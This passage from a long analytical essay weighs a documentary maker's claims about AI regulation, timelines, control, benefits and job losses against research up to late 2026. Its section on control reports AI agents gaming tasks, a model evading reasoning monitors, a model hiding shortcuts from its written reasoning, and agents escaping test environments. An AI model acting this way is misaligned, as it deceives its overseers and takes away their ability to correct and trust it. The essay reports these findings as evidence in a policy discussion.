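Schei wants the public involved as well as lawmakers. She told Sándor that "all of our diverse voices should have a say" and that people need to stay informed and take responsibility for their societies. Microsoft described her film as a wake-up call. She doesn't explain how people would have their say, whether through elections, citizens' assemblies or seats on a regulator.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft made a more definite proposal in their discussion. He wanted "multiple stakeholders" to decide together and cited the Partnership on AI, in which technology companies discuss good practice with groups such as Human Rights Watch. But companies can take part in such discussions without giving up any control. Access Now left the partnership in October 2020, saying it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes.

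European citizens had a formal way to ask for the kind of ban Schei had praised. Reclaim Your Face, a petition against biometric mass surveillance launched in 2021, needed a million signatures to oblige the Commission to respond. It collected fewer than 100,000. Organised groups helped to shape the AI Act, but the wider public mostly did not take part. This supports Schei's view that people need waking up, but also suggests that it is hard to do.

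Her film *iHuman* started some of the discussion she wanted. Ejsing's *AI is not magic* used it as the starting point for an interview about regulation and democratic control with Gry Hasselbalch, an adviser to an EU initiative on AI ethics. A documentary can prompt this kind of discussion among people who already watch documentaries about technology, but there is no evidence that *iHuman* changed a law or moved public opinion more widely.

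### Biden's initiative and what Trump did with it

On 20 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump's second election victory, Schei spoke on a panel at a film-industry conference in Oslo. Her only known comment on AI since the release of ChatGPT appears in a report by Nordisk Film & TV Fond, a Nordic film-funding body. She said politicians were insanely far behind on how to regulate AI and should have taken courses like the one offered at the conference. She also mentioned summits in San Francisco that were trying to establish "Biden's initiative" before Trump, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel arrived. According to her, they had already said that the first thing they would do was take it apart.

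She seems to have been combining President Biden's executive order of October 2023 with that week's meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The network was made up of government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The Republican election platform had promised to repeal the order but hadn't mentioned the network.

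Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and three days later told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The Commerce Department kept the American safety institute, but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks and American competitiveness. The White House replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI but kept chief AI officers in each agency and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. The international network continued, though it dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

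Schei was right about the order, which wasn't hard to predict, but too sweeping about the rest. She was also mostly wrong about who would be in charge. Thiel took no government post, and Musk spent a few months cutting federal agencies before leaving in May 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had worked with both of them at PayPal, was the adviser who led on AI policy.

### The international red line in late 2026

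The closest thing to the framework Schei described is a treaty on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Norway were among the first to sign. It is meant to be legally binding, but it excludes national defence and leaves each state to assess whether any uses need a ban. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, but governments had not done so as of early December 2026.

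States had made a little progress on autonomous weapons. Katja Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs recalls that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged states in 2023 to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. On 21 November 2026, a UN meeting in Geneva agreed only to develop rules within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement left open whether the rules would be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a significant achievement. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots said that delaying a binding treaty put civilians at risk.

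States disagree about where to set limits on AI in weapons, much as Schei expected. Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University, who studies the negotiations, finds that all states want human control over weapons but mean different things by it. The United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada hold that people can exercise control while designing and testing a weapon, and that AI may then "press the button". Other states hold that only a commander may do so. A treaty that merely required human control would therefore hide the disagreement.

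Broader agreements are weaker still. On 23 November, Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Schei asked for nearly the same thing in 2020, and it is still only a request. Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

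### Objections to her proposals

Some critics think AI rules are already too strict. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the burden without reducing it much. Schei's halt would go much further than the Act, and she doesn't discuss what people would lose by going without a system that would have helped them in the meantime.

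A more awkward objection for her is that regulation can strengthen the companies she wants to restrain. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that leading AI companies were using safety arguments to seek rules that would shut out competitors. LeCun's employer had its own interest in light regulation, but there is evidence from privacy law that rules can favour large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites when the EU's data protection law took effect. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, though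 it lasted in advertising.

European lawmakers have taken this objection seriously. According to Orrick, the amendments extend simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees that also stay below certain financial limits. Schei could accept this relief without giving up anything important, since her complaint is about a handful of giant companies.

Rules can also move power from companies to governments without making either more accountable. The researcher Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann make this argument in MCML's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), warning that the mechanisms that protect people from misinformation and harmful content in AI can also be used for censorship, and that whoever decides what models may output gains influence over what society knows. Schei made the same complaint about Google and Facebook. She doesn't say what would stop a government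 from doing the same, and an international framework would need the consent of some governments that already censor.

Another doubt is whether rival states will ever agree to binding rules. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing that a major global convention on military AI was unlikely in the short term and recommended pragmatic dialogue instead, according to Carol Yang of the *South China Morning Post*. David Sully, a technology executive who supports regulation, told UN News (2025) that enforcement would be a "huge obstacle". Sully used to work for the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, which leave forensic traces. An AI-guided weapon leaves no comparable trace, so a state that kept to an agreement could not easily tell whether its rivals had done the same.

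But rivals sometimes agree on something narrow. Four days before Schei spoke in Oslo, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement wasn't binding and didn't provide for inspections. Willing states can also go ahead without the rest, as they did when they signed the ban on cluster munitions in Oslo in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined. Some observers of the Geneva talks now favour this route because the present forum needs the consent of all 128 member states. It could produce a real red line fairly soon, though probably without the countries whose weapons matter most.

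Schei said at the Microsoft forum that regulating AI is "incredibly complicated", but "just because it's complicated doesn't mean that we should just ...". This is a fair answer to people who want to wait for a universal agreement, since the AI Act took more than three years to negotiate and still produced bans that companies now have to obey. It doesn't answer LeCun or Ball and Hackemann, who worry that the rules might work and leave power in the wrong hands.

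## How capable, useful and dangerous AI is: Schei and those who disagree

Schei usually complains about the people who control AI rather than AI itself. But she ended her interview with Sándor by warning that people must stay in control of AI "so that AI doesn't end up controlling us".

When a company or government misuses AI, the system does what its owner wants and other people suffer. If people lose control of AI, it does something nobody wanted, and its owner suffers along with everyone else. Reducing one of these dangers can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. For example, a method that made AI follow orders perfectly would solve much of the control problem, but it would also help a dictator misuse AI.

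Schei doesn't separate them. Her closing warning about "AI controlling us" could mean companies steering people through software, since earlier in the interview she had described companies tracking and influencing people through algorithms. But three months before the interview, she had also said that AI would soon be as clever as people, so she probably meant the warning literally as well.

Her film connects the two dangers. In Piroddi's transcript a speaker, evidently Ilya Sutskever, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any human task better than a human. He thinks such systems would by default treat people the way people treat animals. People don't hate animals, he says, but don't ask their permission before building a highway. He adds that if several teams race to build AGI first, they will have less time to make sure it cares about humans. On this account,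 the rivalry between owners, which Schei complains about most, also makes loss of control likely.

### How soon AI would match people

In November 2019 Schei told Business Doc Europe that, after spending so long among the people developing AI, she believed it would be "just as smart or smarter than us very soon". She cited the speed of progress and the growing supply of computing power and data. She knew many people disagreed, but she didn't think the people in her film were delusional.

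She gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to test, but it was bolder than what most specialists expected. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years.

The linguist Emily Bender thinks such forecasts are hype. She was criticising another film, *The AI Doc* by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, who had interviewed her for it. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call it hype of the "doomer-booster variety". They argue that those who predict catastrophe and those who predict paradise both believe in a technology that doesn't exist. They also complain that the film lumps very different products together as "AI" and leaves wild claims unchallenged. One interviewee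 says that AI can generate images "from scratch", when these systems depend on enormous collections of existing pictures. Muldowney and Bender prefer Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which covers environmental damage, exploitative labour and the roots of machine learning in statistics and eugenics.

Some of this criticism would apply to *iHuman* too. Muldowney and Bender mock the idea that enough computing power and data will produce the imagined machines, and those were two of Schei's reasons for saying they would come "very soon". Ny Tid's reviewer had already remarked that technology futurists' dramatic warnings sound more like advertising. But *iHuman* also spends considerable time on things that had already happened, such as the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, China, and those scenes would remain relevant even if AGI never came.

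Mathematics is probably the best test of whether the technology was imaginary. In October 2021, OpenAI reported in *Solving math word problems* that its system had scored 55 per cent on school problems on which a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge recalled guiding it until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

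Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the right form. Office work is messier. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. According to its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. So AI is not yet "as smart as us" at everything. Still, Schei's forecast looks a good deal better in 2026 than it did in 2019. Bender's talk of imaginary technology looks worse, though Bender's complaints about labour and the environment don't depend on how capable AI is.

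Eric Horvitz of Microsoft took a position between the two when he and Schei spoke in April 2021. He did not deny that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, might come, but he told her that there would be no "pop" in which it suddenly appeared and that people would be "learning as we go". The record in mathematics partly supports him, since anyone following the field could watch the models progress from school problems to the Olympiad and then to research. But that progress took only five years, which is less time than the EU needs to bring its rules on hiring software into force.

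### Whether people can stay in control

Horvitz expected people to be "careful and wise" with AI, and he thought democratic societies had a reassuring record of adapting to new technology. According to Microsoft's summary, Schei agreed only that people can still make the right decisions. She said society was at a crossroads and had to shape a future in which it kept control.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the neural networks used in speech recognition, doesn't share that goal. He says in *iHuman* that as a boy he wanted to build something that would learn to become smarter than himself, so that he could retire and let it solve the problems he couldn't. He calls himself "not a very human-centric person" and sees humanity as a stepping stone towards something greater. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's*, he predicts that the near future will centre on humans, but that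 AIs will then spread through the galaxy to places where humans can't follow. He compares this change to the origin of life.

He also argued in a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG that people needn't be afraid. He said that AIs would become much smarter than humans, but that most beings are mainly interested in those similar to themselves, so very clever AIs would presumably be interested in one another and leave people alone. Sutskever's highway example is a good reply, because the builders have no interest in the animals, yet the animals lose their land.

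Schmidhuber thinks regulation will fail, partly because scientists are too curious to obey it. He compares AI to fire, which can spread without human help and has killed people, but was so useful that nobody was going to stop its development. Fire is a strange example for an argument against regulation, because people have adopted building codes, fire brigades and laws against arson. His deeper disagreement with Schei is about values. Even if she could prove that AI would displace humanity, he might not think it a tragedy.

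Recent tests give some reason to doubt that control is keeping pace. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security company Gray Swan reports how often AI agents cheat, meaning that they get a task marked as done in a way that defeats its purpose. The best model cheated in fewer than 1% of runs and the worst in more than half. OpenAI found that in some tests one of its newest models was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the safety report quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

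Training can also teach a model to conceal what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then mentioned them less but more often took them without saying so. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, which is the kind of learning Horvitz had in mind. The case also shows that an attempt to correct a model can easily hide the problem from the people monitoring it.

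Egan reports in *Godfather of AI* that AI agents escaped their test environments and did damage in the real world, and that this alarmed even Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist. Hinton expects AI to become harder to control as it gets smarter. This falls short of the takeover in Sutskever's analogy, but it is difficult to call it careful and wise.

Horvitz now sounds more worried. In February 2026 he called for AI governance and predicted changes to the "trajectory of human existence" whose full effects people would not understand for decades, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). Four months later, Udinmwen's *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (2026) described an editorial in which Horvitz and Robert West warned that the time left to understand AI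 was running short and that AI might soon understand people far better than people understand it. These warnings fit his earlier forecast that superintelligence would not arrive overnight, but fit less well with his confidence that people would learn fast enough.

His employer is now trying to build superintelligence. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* promises a kind that works "within limits" and keeps humanity in control. Compton (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*, reports that Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, also called for broader access to AI. Schei would probably ask which humans would be in control. If Microsoft kept its promise perfectly, that would remove her fear of runaway machines, but Microsoft would still be very powerful. Owners therefore seem the more basic worry in her case, because they decide how fast to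 build AI and when to release it, and those choices affect both dangers. Schmidhuber is unusual in not treating either danger as a reason to stop.

### Weighing the benefits against the harms

At the premiere Schei said that AI had "amazing potential for good". She mentioned cures for diseases such as cancer, and said that Amnesty and UNICEF, whom she had met during production, had received grants to use AI to reach more people. But she thought the challenges, above all biased decisions in hiring, insurance and policing, "totally outweighed" these benefits. In February 2020 she added unemployment to the challenges. By April 2021 she called herself optimistic and praised "really great, positive developments", especially in health.

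This probably has more to do with the setting than with a change of mind. She had also praised medical uses in 2019, she still brought up autonomous weapons in 2021, and six months later she criticized the industry as harshly as before. The one new reason for hope was the EU's draft law, published that same month.

Schei had good evidence on predictive policing, in which police use software to predict where crime will occur. A speaker in *iHuman* explains the feedback loop in which police stop Black and Hispanic people more often, the software uses records of those stops to choose where to send officers, and the officers make more arrests in those places, which are added to the records. Lum and Isaac had simulated this in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), using drug crime in Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was roughly similar across the city's racial groups, but an algorithm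 using police records would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

Health, the field she praised, has the same problem. A month before her premiere, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The algorithm, which helped American health systems choose patients for extra care, used a patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness. It underestimated how sick Black patients were because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 18 to 47 per cent.

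Horvitz's main medical example was a safety net that would catch doctors' errors and warn them when a patient was getting worse. Hospitals already had such systems, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) found that a common one missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. AI has done better in cancer screening. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists working with AI detected at least as many breast cancers as pairs of radiologists without it, and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read.

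"Totally outweighed" is too strong for such a mixture, and Schei never compares AI with the people it would replace. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with New York judges deciding whom to jail before trial. In the paper's simulation, the algorithm could have jailed about 42 per cent fewer people without any increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This does not answer her point about humane due process, since a defendant may want a judge to listen as well as predict, but it is also not very humane to keep someone in jail because a judge predicted badly.

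### Ten million jobs

The most specific forecast Schei repeated is about driverless cars. A speaker in the film says that they will probably reduce accidents but that "you're going to lose 10 million jobs" in the United States. Neither Schei nor the speaker gave a source or a date.

The figure of 10 million was too high even as an estimate of the jobs at risk. Beede, Powers and Ingram (2017), in *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, a study for the US Department of Commerce, counted 15.5 million workers whose occupations driverless vehicles could affect. Only 3.8 million of them drove for a living. The other 11.7 million, such as repairers and home care aides, drove to get to their main work, which would still need doing if the car drove itself. Job losses would reach 10 million only if every professional driver lost their job, along with more than half of these other workers.

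Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). At two rides an hour, that is the work of roughly 6,000 full-time drivers. The forecast about accidents has been more accurate. Waymo found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

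Schei also spoke of a "rise in unemployment" and pointed to homelessness in San Francisco. American unemployment was 3.6 per cent in January 2020, close to its lowest in fifty years. By her own account, people in San Francisco were losing their homes because technology companies had driven up housing costs, a problem caused by the industry's wealth rather than automation. She welcomed automation for dangerous and boring work, but asked what would give people's lives purpose if machines did the rest.

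Schmidhuber told BCG that countries with many robots, such as Germany and Japan, have low unemployment, and that it is easier to predict which jobs will disappear than which will replace them. Research on Germany partly supports him. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and colleagues, 2021) found that new service jobs fully made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. The burden fell mostly on young people just starting work.

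Something similar may be happening with AI in offices. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total employment has not noticeably dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring in Canada. Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI cannot explain all of the decline.
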